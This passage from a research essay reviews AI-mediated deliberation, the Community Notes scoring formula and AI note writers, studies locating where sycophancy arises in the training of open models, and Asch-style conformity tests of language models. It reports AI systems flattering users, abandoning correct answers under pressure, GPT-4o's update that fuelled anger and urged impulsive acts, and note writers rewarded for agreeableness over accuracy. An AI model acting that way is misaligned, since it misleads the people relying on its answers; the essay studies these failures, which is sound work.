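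This is a reasonable way to settle a dispute about priorities, but it would work badly on a question with a right answer. Someone who has solved the card puzzle needs the others to change their cards, and a statement halfway between the two answers doesn't help. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the machine can't check facts and that ill-informed opinions may produce an ill-informed statement. In their virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%. Such assemblies normally hear from experts before deliberating, but this one did not.

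### Facilitators that people liked

The Habermas Machine collects opinions privately. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) instead put ordinary chat models into live conversations. In two studies, 879 people in groups of three chatted for five minutes and then each divided a budget among three charities. The groups that agreed most had the most influence over a real donation of $7,200.

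The first study compared three models as facilitators. In the second, Gemini 2.5 Flash either summarised the discussion or asked questions when the discussion went wrong, for example when a group settled on an answer without giving reasons. Neither approach significantly increased agreement compared with having no facilitator. Agreement had little room to increase, because at least half the groups reached the maximum score.

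Participants nevertheless preferred the facilitated discussions, and many wrote that the facilitator made sure everyone was heard. But the transcripts show that speaking turns were no more evenly divided with a facilitator, and the three participants together took 14 turns per round instead of 15.

The facilitators also influenced where the money went. The share for one charity, the Global Fund for Women, was 5.5 percentage points lower with the questioning facilitator than with no facilitator. Parisi and colleagues suggest that the models repeated participants' unusual proposals in their summaries, which made those proposals seem more official. The analysis was exploratory, but it shows that a group's agreement score can stay the same while its decision changes. A developer who trained a facilitator on these participants' preferences would be rewarding the feeling of inclusion, which doesn't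 guarantee a fairer or better decision.

### How Community Notes scores a note

On X, volunteers write short notes that correct posts or add context, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). An algorithm then decides which notes everyone can see. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, gives its core formula, which predicts the rating that user u will give note n:

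predicted rating = μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) × f(n)

The global mean μ is the general level of ratings, and i(u) is the rater's generosity. The two f terms are viewpoint factors, one for the rater and one for the note. Their product is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side and negative when they are opposed. The note's score, i(n), is what remains after accounting for the other terms. The algorithm chooses these values together to make the predictions fit the ratings, with penalties that keep the values small. To appear publicly, a note needs an i(n) of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint factor between −0.5 and 0.5, and must pass several further checks.

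The algorithm infers the viewpoint factors from which raters tend to agree with each other, without any labels for which side a rater is on. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that these factors correspond closely to left and right in politics.

Suppose 80 raters have a viewpoint factor of +1 and 20 have a factor of −1, and that μ and i(u) add up to 0.35 for every rater. Two notes each receive 80 helpful ratings and 20 unhelpful ones.

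| | Helpful ratings from the 80 | Helpful ratings from the 20 | f(n) | i(n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 80 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Note B | 64 | 16 | 0 | 0.45 |

For note A, the formula has to predict 1 for the large camp and 0 for the small one. This requires f(n) = 0.50 and i(n) = 0.15, since 0.35 + 0.15 + 0.50 = 1 and 0.35 + 0.15 − 0.50 = 0. The viewpoint term accounts for most of the large camp's support, and the note fails. Both camps gave note B an average of 0.8, so its viewpoint factor is 0 and its score is 0.45. A simple majority vote would have treated the two notes the same.

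These figures leave out the penalties, which matter most for notes with few ratings. According to Laprevotte, they have the same effect as starting each note with about nine ratings of zero helpfulness. Note B would score 0.41 with 100 ratings but 0.24 with ten. X publishes about 9% of notes, and many of the rest are waiting for more ratings. Laprevotte examined 529,847 such notes that had met every requirement except the score, and found that about a third would have reached 0.40 if further ratings had resembled the first ones. A model trained to treat every unpublished note as bad would therefore learn partly from how few people had seen the note.

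### Why agreement between opponents is better evidence

The jury theorem assumes that voters judge independently, but members of a political camp often share the same loyalties and news sources. An approving vote from the other side is therefore stronger evidence than another vote from the same side.

Suppose half of all notes criticising Green politicians are accurate. Orange supporters like these notes and approve 90% of the accurate ones and 70% of the inaccurate ones. Green supporters approve 60% of the accurate ones and 10% of the inaccurate ones. If we know only that Orange supporters approved a note, it has a 56% chance of being accurate (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7)). If both camps approve it and they make mistakes independently, the chance rises to 89% (0.54 / (0.54 + 0.07)). Most of the information comes from the approval of Green supporters, who had a reason to reject the note.

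The calculation fails if the camps share an error, as the code reviewers did after they had all read the same mistaken documentation. The algorithm can only reward agreement across the divisions it has found in past ratings, and left and right may hold the same mistaken belief about nutrition, for example.

The rule also blocks true notes that one side rejects. In the example, 46% of accurate notes fail to win both camps. If the subject is so sensitive that Green supporters approve only 10% of accurate notes and 5% of inaccurate ones, 91% of accurate notes fail. Accurate notes then make up 49% of all failed notes, almost the same share as before anyone voted. A note's failure can therefore be hardly any evidence that it is inaccurate, even when approval by both camps would be good evidence that it is accurate.

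### Whether the published notes are accurate

*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites the most favourable evidence, a 2024 study by Matthew Allen and colleagues in which 97% of the examined notes about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. That rate is high, but there are plenty of official sources on vaccines. The figure also doesn't show how much the scoring rule contributed, which would require comparing published notes with rejected ones.

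*Fact-check?* (2026) compares Community Notes with the verdicts of Grok, X's chatbot, on 19,042 posts that users had asked it to check. Volunteers wrote notes disputing 25.4% of the posts that Grok judged false and 10.0% of those it judged true. Among posts with such notes, X displayed one on 27.5% of those Grok judged false and 15.5% of those it judged true. The ratings therefore moderately favoured notes on posts that Grok also judged false. These figures also imply that about 93% of the posts Grok judged false displayed no such note.

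Grok's verdicts can be wrong, and Grok models now write many of the notes, so the verdicts and the notes may share errors. Some notes that appear mistaken are also sound, because 37.4% of the displayed notes on posts that Grok judged true addressed the framing, outdated information or a side detail without disputing the main claim.

Raters may rely on outside checks as well as on one another. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) finds links to professional fact-checkers in 7% of the English notes rated helpful and 1% of those rated not helpful. If raters follow these sources, some of the accuracy of their consensus comes from people outside the group.

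### Whether raters vote for the expected outcome

Agreement between opponents loses its value as evidence if they are trying to agree. In September 2022, Community Notes introduced Rating Impact, a score that rises when a volunteer's ratings match a note's final status and falls when they don't. New volunteers need a high enough score before they can write notes, so those who want to write have a reason to rate notes as they expect others to.

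Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, compared ratings from before and after the change. The share of raters on the minority side of the viewpoint scale fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained moved closer to the centre. Among 1,202 raters active in both periods, the correlation between their ratings and how well a note matched their viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The share of minority raters' ratings that went to notes on controversial subjects also fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters.

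The researchers explain this with a simple model in which a rater reports a mixture of a private opinion and the expected verdict:

reported rating = ρ × private opinion + (1 − ρ) × expected verdict

A rater might privately give a note 0.2 but expect the final verdict to be 1. If the rater weighs the two equally (ρ = 0.5), the reported rating will be 0.6. If many people in the minority camp do this, the algorithm will find cross-camp support for a note they dislike.

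The evidence is consistent with this account but doesn't establish it. A weaker link between viewpoint and rating could also mean that people had started to judge notes more fairly, which is the program's aim. X relaxed its definition of a helpful note at about the same time, and Elon Musk bought the company that October, so other things were changing too. Long-standing raters did change more than newcomers, which suggests that the arrival of new raters was not the only cause.

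Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more influence to raters whose behaviour is predictable once their viewpoint is known, whether or not they agree with the outcome. This change reduced the average error in predicting the following week's ratings by 5.7%. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, instead give more weight to raters whose judgements, after the viewpoint term is removed, track the whole group's scores. Their method matched the current algorithm's accuracy with 26% to 40% fewer ratings. But accuracy here means closeness to the score a note would get from many more ratings, because there is no agreed record of which notes are good.

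### Training models to write notes

Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, proposed using the ratings to train models that write notes. A reward model would predict how various types of rater would judge a draft. From those predictions, a program would calculate the expected i(n), which would serve as the reward for reinforcement learning. This resembles the method of Bakker and colleagues, with the note score in place of the social welfare function. Li and colleagues call it reinforcement learning from community feedback. (*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the same name for training on citations, which involves no test of agreement between camps.)

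Li and colleagues warn that a model trained this way could learn to write notes that are persuasive and neutral-sounding but false, or to write in a bland style that offends nobody.

SpaceXAI, which runs Community Notes, has since carried out a version of this idea. Miller and colleagues describe its Community Writer, which drafts notes with two models. One is Grok 4.20 with detailed instructions, and the other is CN Grok, which had extra training on data about which notes people had found helpful. A third model, also trained on this data, predicts whether a draft will succeed and filters out weak drafts. Miller and colleagues don't specify whether CN Grok's reward was a predicted note score, so its training may differ from the original proposal.

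The system has done very well by the standard it was built to meet. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X published, while using only 22% of the ratings. All AI-written notes still had to win approval from human raters. Miller and colleagues did not measure whether the notes were accurate.

It is also unclear how much of this success comes from the training. The Community Writer chooses posts on which a note is likely to succeed, drafts up to three notes with each model and submits only the best. It also deletes notes with poor early ratings, sometimes after only three. X rewards every AI writer for being selective, since a writer with a success rate of 10% (after subtracting notes rated unhelpful) can submit 50 notes a day and one with 20% can submit 500.

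Models can also do well without any training on ratings. Li and Bakker used prompts and web searches to build a language model note writer, which published 1,614 notes between November 2025 and January 2026. On a scale from 0 to 1, raters in the political centre scored its notes about 0.10 higher than notes by people. The advantage was smaller among raters nearer either political extreme.

Publication rates are a poor guide to this difference. The table adds figures from the R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* and De, Slaughter and colleagues' *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026).

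| Source | AI notes compared | AI notes published | Human notes published |
|---|---|---|---|
| R Street Institute | All AI writers, September 2025 to March 2026 | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| De and colleagues | All AI writers, February to May 2026 | 14.1% | 9.0% |
| Li and Bakker | Their own writer, against human notes on the same posts | 13.1% | 18.0% |

Li and Bakker's notes did worse on this measure because most of the competing human notes appeared earlier and collected more ratings. When the researchers counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher (0.21 against 0.18).

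De and colleagues mainly studied a newer system in which Grok drafts a note and revises it in response to volunteers' suggestions. The revisions raised the notes' scores, but X published only 1.8% of these notes, partly because few people rated them. Suggestions that included a link or a checkable claim did not raise scores more than other suggestions did, although this finding is based on only 285 revisions.

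Success-based training may also affect which subjects get notes. The model that selects posts for the Community Writer was trained on whether earlier posts had received a published note. If one camp always rejects accurate corrections on a subject, posts on that subject count as failures in the training data, and the model will tend to select fewer like them. On the largest feed, it selected 17% of posts. It also discarded some posts on which people later wrote successful notes, which reduced the share of such posts the system could reach from 73% to 56%.

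SpaceXAI could test directly whether training on ratings improves accuracy, because it already lets both its models submit notes on a random tenth of posts. Independent fact-checkers who don't know which model wrote each draft could judge the two models' drafts for the same posts, including drafts the filters rejected. If CN Grok's notes earn better ratings but contain as many errors as Grok 4.20's, the training has made them more agreeable without making them more accurate.

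## Where sycophancy appears in the training of three open models

Developers of ordinary chatbots also train them on people's ratings, and many researchers blame this for sycophancy. They argue that people prefer answers that agree with them, so preference training teaches the model to agree with its user. If so, the group discussions in the pre-training data may matter little, because a model would learn to please its user whatever that data contained.

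*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) is the usual source for this explanation. They found sycophancy in five assistants. Claude 1.3, for example, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" They then analyzed 15,000 pairs of responses from an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the better response in each pair. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected the choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. But no feature changed a response's chance of being picked by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also raised that chance.

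Training on such preferences had mixed effects. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2's feedback became more biased toward what users liked, and the model repeated more of their mistakes. Yet when Sharma and colleagues used the same preference model to pick the best of several responses, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured fell. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so they thought earlier stages of training probably contributed.

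The best-known example is an update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI finished releasing in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and the users in a small trial liked the update. Since the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, the episode doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

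People's preference for agreement is also weaker than the explanation suggests. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) graded how much responses in three preference datasets agreed with the user, and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In Anthropic's data, people preferred the more agreeable response in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from the public site Chatbot Arena and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has raters in five countries.

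The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate. But when users made mistaken moral claims, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly disfavoured it. Preference data can therefore reward sycophancy, but how much depends on the raters and what they rate.

### Three tests at every stage

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, looked for the training stage at which sycophancy appears. They used three small models whose developers had released a checkpoint, or saved copy, after each main stage: SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), Olmo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion), which is built on Meta's Llama 3.1 base model. After SFT, all three went through preference training with DPO or a variant of it. Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 then had a round of reinforcement learning, which Yang and colleagues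 describe as rewarding verifiable answers. SmolLM3's developers instead merged the preference-trained model with another version.

SycEval tests whether a model abandons correct answers to maths problems and medical questions. When a model got a question right, the researchers sent it eight separate messages arguing for a particular wrong answer. Some only stated the wrong answer, while others claimed expertise, gave a reason or cited an invented paper. Half were replies to the model's answer, and half came before the question in a new conversation. The score is the share of messages that turned a right answer into a wrong one.

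In an opinion test by Ethan Perez and colleagues, users describe themselves and their views before asking a question. For example, a researcher named Mark says he believes in research on how language models work internally, then asks whether most of it is on the wrong track. The score is the share of answers that side with the user, so 50% is neutral.

ELEPHANT tests for sycophancy in advice by having GPT-4o judge whether a reply validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise. Some of the questions come from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, and the test uses posts where the forum decided that the poster had. For those posts, the test therefore compares replies with a group's verdict, not with ground truth.

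| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | Olmo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions | Olmo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
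| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | Olmo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

The base models already abandoned correct answers in 59% to 78% of cases. After supervised fine-tuning, every score was at least 92% of its value after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

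The change at each stage is more informative than the 92% figure, which understates the effect of preference training on opinions because a model that agreed and disagreed equally often would still score 50%. In Tülu 3, SFT raised agreement by 12.7 points and preference training added 7.2, more than a third of the rise up to that point. Olmo 3's largest rise, 11.7 points, came in the last stage. If that stage rewarded only verifiable answers, training a model to answer checkable questions correctly can make it more agreeable on questions that can't be checked.

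SycEval's overall scores combine opposite changes in its two subjects.

| Subject | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | SmolLM3 | 65.6% | 37.0% | 30.7% | 25.2% |
| Maths | Olmo 3 | 76.8% | 46.9% | 53.5% | 60.6% |
| Maths | Tülu 3 | 54.6% | 27.6% | 23.0% | 24.6% |
| Medicine | SmolLM3 | 66.1% | 86.0% | 83.5% | 80.2% |
| Medicine | Olmo 3 | 84.1% | 86.7% | 82.2% | 81.6% |
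| Medicine | Tülu 3 | 61.2% | 79.6% | 69.9% | 71.9% |

SFT made all three models much less likely to change their maths answers in response to an objection. It made SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 much more likely to change their medical answers, though preference training then partly reversed the increase. This may be because a model can check an objection to a sum by reworking it, but can't check a medical fact it has only partly learned in the same way.

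On medical questions, whether the user was right also made little difference to how often the models changed their answers. The final Olmo 3 changed a right answer after 81.6% of wrong corrections, and a wrong answer after 80.0% of right corrections. The figures for SmolLM3 were 80.2% and 85.9%. Tülu 3 distinguished somewhat better between wrong and right corrections, at 71.9% and 84.5%.

On the ELEPHANT benchmark, most of the increase in sycophancy came with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Among coherent replies to open-ended requests for advice, the share that validated the user's feelings rose from 36.9% to 80.9% in SmolLM3. Of the replies written by people, 19.3% did. Some of the increase is probably the politeness developers want from an assistant, and sympathy can be the right response. The base models already often accepted the user's premise, and so did the people.

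### What a base model does with a claim

The SycEval scores for base models are hard to interpret because a base model only continues text. When a message came after the answer, the prompt ended with "Revised Answer:", which implies that the answer should change. When the message came first, the prompt began with a note giving the answer to the question that followed. In most documents that begin this way, the note is correct, so a good text predictor should repeat its answer.

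Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separate how much a claim influences a model from how firmly the model held its answer. They gave multiple-choice questions to 13 checkpoints from five families of models and read the probability of each option. With natural logarithms, they define

lead = log p(model's own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

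push = lead without the suggestion − lead with it

The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. A push of 2 can overturn a lead of 1 but not a lead of 4. Later training made the typical lead two to twenty times as large, so a trained model may change its answer less often even if the claim's push is just as large. This could explain part of the fall in SycEval scores after SFT.

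Every base model already gave more weight to some speakers than to others. A professor who specialised in the topic influenced the models more than a stranger "who gets these things wrong almost every time". Yao and colleagues compared pairs of such suggestions in base models and in the finished models trained from them. In 196 of 200 cases, the suggestion with the stronger effect on the base model also had the stronger effect on the finished one. This is the clearest evidence so far that a form of status deference comes from pre-training. But the effect in base models was small. Mentioning an option without endorsing it had at least half the effect of the professor's statement. Giving the professor more weight is also sensible when the model has no other information.

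The three base models that Yao and colleagues could test mostly kept their answers when the user objected without naming another answer ("Are you sure? I don't think that's right."). Every later checkpoint gave up correct answers more often than its base model did, even after accounting for how firmly it held them. Tülu 3 did this most after SFT and less after preference training, while OLMo 2 did it more after every stage. When the user named a wrong answer instead, the later checkpoints switched to it on 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly.

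Giving in when a user is displeased therefore seems to come mainly from assistant training, while treating a stated answer as informative comes from learning to predict text. SycEval can't separate these two habits because all its messages state a wrong answer.

The timing varies between models. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 30 models through 741 checkpoints. They wrote a moral verdict into the conversation as if the model had given it, then had the user disagree. They measured how much more often the model reversed the verdict after the disagreement than after a neutral remark. In Olmo 3, this difference in probability rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps of midtraining, when the developers introduced data containing instructions and responses. In Apertus, it stayed low until supervised fine-tuning. K2-Horizon already yielded to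 disagreement at its first released checkpoint.

Huang and Cai found that most base models yielded even to objections that named no alternative. This may not conflict with Yao and colleagues' findings, because Huang and Cai's questions had only two verdicts, "wrong" and "acceptable", so rejecting one implied the other.

They also found that a model's average rate of yielding can stay steady while the questions on which it yields change. For Tülu 3, they used the checkpoint after preference training to predict where the final model would yield. This removed 85% of the prediction error that remained after accounting for the model's behaviour without pressure, compared with 19% when they used another model trained from the same base. Later training can thus determine which questions a model is sycophantic on, even if it adds little to its overall sycophancy.

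### Scoring the training data

Yang and colleagues also tried to identify the data that teaches sycophancy. They began with a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They ran 450 items from the opinion test through each final model twice, once with the answer that agreed with the user and once with the other answer. The average difference in activations at the answer gives a direction:

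v = (1/N) Σ [a(promptᵢ, agreeing answer) − a(promptᵢ, other answer)]

To test whether this direction affects behaviour, the researchers added it to the activations while the models answered 20 requests for approval. One came from a hiker who had told a group to navigate by moss instead of a map. A judge model rated the sycophancy of the answers out of 100. The rating rose from 23.0 to 49.5 for SmolLM3 and from 21.5 to 41.8 for Tülu 3. For Olmo 3 it rose only from 27.2 to 28.0, though adding the direction at a different layer raised it by 7.2 points.

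They then scored samples of the training data by projecting them onto the direction:

score(x) = (ā(x) − m) · v/‖v‖

Here ā(x) is the average activation over the text and m is the average for all the sampled training data. A positive score means the text moves the activations further in the agreeing direction than the average text does. For chat data, only the assistant's replies count. The table also includes the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, whose labels come from Reddit votes, although it is not one of the three models' scored preference sets.

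| Data | SmolLM3 | Olmo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training text | −0.069 | −0.077 | −0.034 |
| SFT responses | +0.025 | +0.052 | +0.014 |
| Preferred responses in preference training | +0.025 | +0.066 | +0.001 |
| Reddit replies that voters preferred | −0.114 | −0.155 | −0.142 |
| Reddit replies that voters rejected | −0.120 | −0.165 | −0.149 |

Pre-training text scored lowest of the models' training data, although the figure for Tülu 3 comes from substitute text because Meta hasn't released Llama's corpus. The Reddit replies scored lower still. Yang and colleagues warn that part of this gap reflects style, since people wrote the replies and models wrote much of the other data. They consider the difference between preferred and rejected replies a cleaner measure. The preferred reply scored higher in only about 52% of pairs.

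These scores give no sign that forum discussion is an especially rich source of sycophancy, but they don't rule out other effects. The direction comes from examples of a model agreeing with a user who has just described their views, so commenters who copy one another or defer to a senior member may not produce the same activations.

The direction probably also measures something other than sycophancy. SmolLM3's highest-scoring dataset contains summaries of friendly workplace messages. In one example, the writer of the message agrees completely with a plan for more regular meetings, and the summary reports that "Michael is pleased with the progress" and agrees. The summary accurately reports someone else's agreement and flatters nobody. The top datasets for Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 are maths problems about invented people, such as a Mr. Johnson who takes his children to the pool. Yang and colleagues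 note that high-scoring texts tend to contain cheerful words and named people, so the score may partly track a friendly tone.

The dataset ranking is also more stable for Olmo 3 than for Tülu 3. When the researchers used a direction from the base model instead of the final model, Olmo 3's datasets came out in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.91), while Tülu 3's two rankings were only weakly correlated (0.18).

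### Whether the results clear preference training

Yang and colleagues argue that SFT exposes models to more sycophancy than preference training does, because its data scores about as high as preference data and the models process 7 to 43 times as many examples during SFT, counting repeated passes. But the average score matters less in DPO than in SFT, because a pair of equally sycophantic responses does not train a model to become more sycophantic. The relevant figure for DPO is the gap between preferred and rejected responses. Preferred responses scored 0.020 to 0.025 higher in all three models, so the preference data did favour whatever the direction measures.

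Preferences may also have entered through the SFT data. Frontier models that had already gone through preference training wrote a sizeable portion of it. A small model that imitates them could pick up a habit that human raters rewarded in another company's model. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't detect this. Their Reddit comparison doesn't help much, because it contains no responses from those models.

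The preference stage in these models may have involved few human judgements. One of Olmo 3's four preference sets is labelled "llm_judged", and one of SmolLM3's two is labelled with the names of a large and a small Qwen model. If models supplied most of the labels, the results provide little evidence about training directly on users' approval, as OpenAI did with thumbs-up ratings for GPT-4o. Camila Blank and colleagues, whom Yao and colleagues cite, found that yielding to challenges grew mainly at the preference stage.

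Deliberately changing a model's rewards can make it more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained copies of a three-billion-parameter Llama model with a judge whose grading instructions either emphasised or suppressed values such as empathy and supportiveness. They chose values likely to make the judge favour agreement. After 1,000 steps, the copies trained with the emphasised values agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often. The effect is modest, but the experiment provides causal evidence, which scoring a dataset can't.

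I read the results from the three models as good evidence that preference training is not the only source of sycophancy, and often not the stage where it first appears. They don't show that people's preferences play no part in it. All three models are small, and larger ones may develop differently.

### Training with and without discussions

None of these studies changes only the amount of group discussion in a model's pre-training data. Searches found no controlled experiment that adds or removes discussion threads and then measures sycophancy, though a broader study of removing whole sources from training data may include one. The jump that Huang and Cai report in Olmo 3's midtraining is close to such a test, but they point out that the data, the objective and the length of training changed together. Kandpal and colleagues trained small models on single sources but didn't test them for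 sycophancy.

Olmo 3's open checkpoints and data make such an experiment practical. A researcher could start three copies from the end of the first pre-training stage, before yielding jumped. One copy would train on forum threads and code reviews, another on articles about the same subjects with the same number of tokens, and the third on the same threads with the replies removed. All three would then receive identical SFT. Testing them before and after SFT would show whether any difference persists after training as an assistant.

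The tests would need to include right corrections, wrong corrections, and objections that name no answer. If the copy trained on full threads changed its answer more often after every kind of objection, it would have learned to go along with whoever spoke last. If it accepted more of the right corrections and no more of the wrong ones, training on people's arguments would have made it better at judging them.

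## One model facing a group that disagrees with it

A model working with other models may find that they all agree on an answer different from its own. To test how a model responds in this situation, researchers have adapted an experiment that the psychologist Solomon Asch first ran in 1951.

Asch showed small groups of students a line and asked each student to say aloud which of three other lines matched it. All but one of the students were actors. On 12 of the 18 rounds, the actors agreed on the same wrong line before the real participant spoke. People who did the task alone almost never made a mistake, but participants facing the actors gave the group's wrong answer about 32% of the time, and about three quarters of them did so at least once. *Manufacturing Pessimism* criticizes accounts of the experiment for stressing these figures over the 68% of answers that stayed independent. *The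 power of social influence*, which reports a newer replication, gives an average error rate of 25% across 44 close replications. When one actor gave the right answer, conformity fell to about 5.5%, according to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026).

In interviews afterwards, some participants said they had come to doubt their own judgement. Others had known the right answer but didn't want to stand out. Following the group out of doubt can be sensible, since other people's answers are evidence. A test of whether a model seeks the truth must therefore measure both when and how often it follows a group.

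### From line lengths to exam questions

In *Conformity in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote conversations in which one to nine participants gave the same wrong answer before the model spoke. The factual questions were all ones that the model had answered correctly alone. The models were small open ones from four families, and all of them sometimes switched to the group's answer. When the participants gave wrong answers that differed from one another, Llama 3's accuracy hardly fell, so the agreement mattered more than the errors. Models also switched more often when they had given their original answer a lower probability.

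The base models conformed more than the versions trained as assistants, which suggests that conformity comes partly from pre-training. But when five participants in a transcript have chosen B, the sixth is likely to choose B too, so a base model could predict B even if it would answer differently on its own. Repetition may also contribute, since conformity fell when Zhu and colleagues stated in a single sentence that everyone had chosen B instead of listing each answer.

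Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, tested how a group's track record affects a model's answers. When six other agents agreed on a wrong answer, five large models abandoned an average of 23.5% of the answers they had got right alone. The figure rose to 31.3% when the agents had been right in earlier rounds. When the agents had been wrong in earlier rounds but then gave the right answer, the models got wrong 47.2% of the questions they had answered correctly alone. Weng and colleagues count this as conformity too, but it looks more like distrust, because the models were rejecting the group's answer.

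Their results for two sizes of Qwen2 show why a single rate of yielding is hard to interpret. The 7-billion-parameter version corrected 98.7% of its mistakes when the group was right and abandoned 95.3% of its correct answers when the group was wrong. The 72-billion-parameter version corrected 56.1% and abandoned 28.9%. The larger model yielded less often in both cases, but its yielding depended much more on whether the group was right.

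### Twenty-three models under pressure

In the largest of these studies, *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) collected more than a million graded responses from 23 open-weight models (models anyone can download) on three tests. MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, GPQA has very hard multiple-choice science questions, and SimpleQA has questions with short factual answers, such as a date or a name, and no options to choose from.

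Each model first answered alone. It then received the same question in a new prompt that included the answers of up to four other AI assistants but not its own earlier answer. The table shows the share of correct first answers that the average model changed to the wrong answer its peers had given.

| What the prompt reported | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong assistant | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
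| Three wrong, one right | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four wrong, stated plainly | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| Four wrong, claiming certainty | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| Four wrong, with a short reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

When the models abandoned a correct answer under plain unanimous pressure, they switched to the answer the group had named 84% to 89% of the time. On a question with three wrong options, random switching would produce about 33%, so the models weren't just becoming erratic.

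Some of the abandoned answers were probably lucky guesses. The models averaged 36.9% on GPQA, where blind guessing scores 25%. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, then

0.369 = k + (1 − k)/4

This gives k = 0.16, so up to 57% of the right answers could be guesses, which are reasonable to abandon when others disagree. Hussain and Nielbo therefore looked separately at right answers that a model had kept when one assistant gave a wrong answer. The group of four still overturned 14.7% of these on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA. These lower figures may understate the group's effect, because the filter also removes answers that were not guesses but that a model gave up when one assistant disagreed.

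On every test, peers who claimed certainty were less persuasive to at least 21 of the 23 models. Zhu and colleagues had found that a confident tone increased conformity, but they tested older models and used more conversational phrases, such as "Sure thing", whereas Hussain and Nielbo's assistants were "absolutely certain". Adding a reason made the peers slightly more persuasive on average, but only in 12 to 16 of the models, depending on the test. Hussain and Nielbo take this to mean that models treat a reason as evidence, but the reason they used, that the answer "aligns with the standard interpretation", gives no evidence for the answer.

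More accurate models conformed less, with a correlation of −0.64 on MMLU and −0.49 on GPQA. The number of parameters a model uses at a time made no detectable difference. Weng and colleagues found larger models more independent, but they compared sizes within a family, where the larger version is usually also more accurate, so the two results need not conflict. Across the 57 MMLU subjects, the models' average accuracy correlated even more strongly with their conformity (−0.92). On SimpleQA, the models conformed more often on numbers (77.5%) and dates (74.4%) than on people's names (59.8%).

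### Why refusing to yield is not enough

It is sensible for a model to defer to its peers more often on subjects it knows less about, if those peers are usually right. Hussain and Nielbo therefore measured both resistance and receptivity. Resistance is the share of a model's correct answers that it keeps when its peers agree on a wrong one. Receptivity is the share of its wrong answers that it corrects when its peers agree on the right one.

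Suppose a model alone gets 70 of 100 questions right. Its peers are unanimous on every question and right on 80% of them, regardless of whether the model is right. They will then be wrong on 14 of the 70 questions it answered correctly and right on 24 of the 30 it missed. If the model always keeps a correct answer that its peers share, its final score is

56 + 14 × resistance + 24 × receptivity

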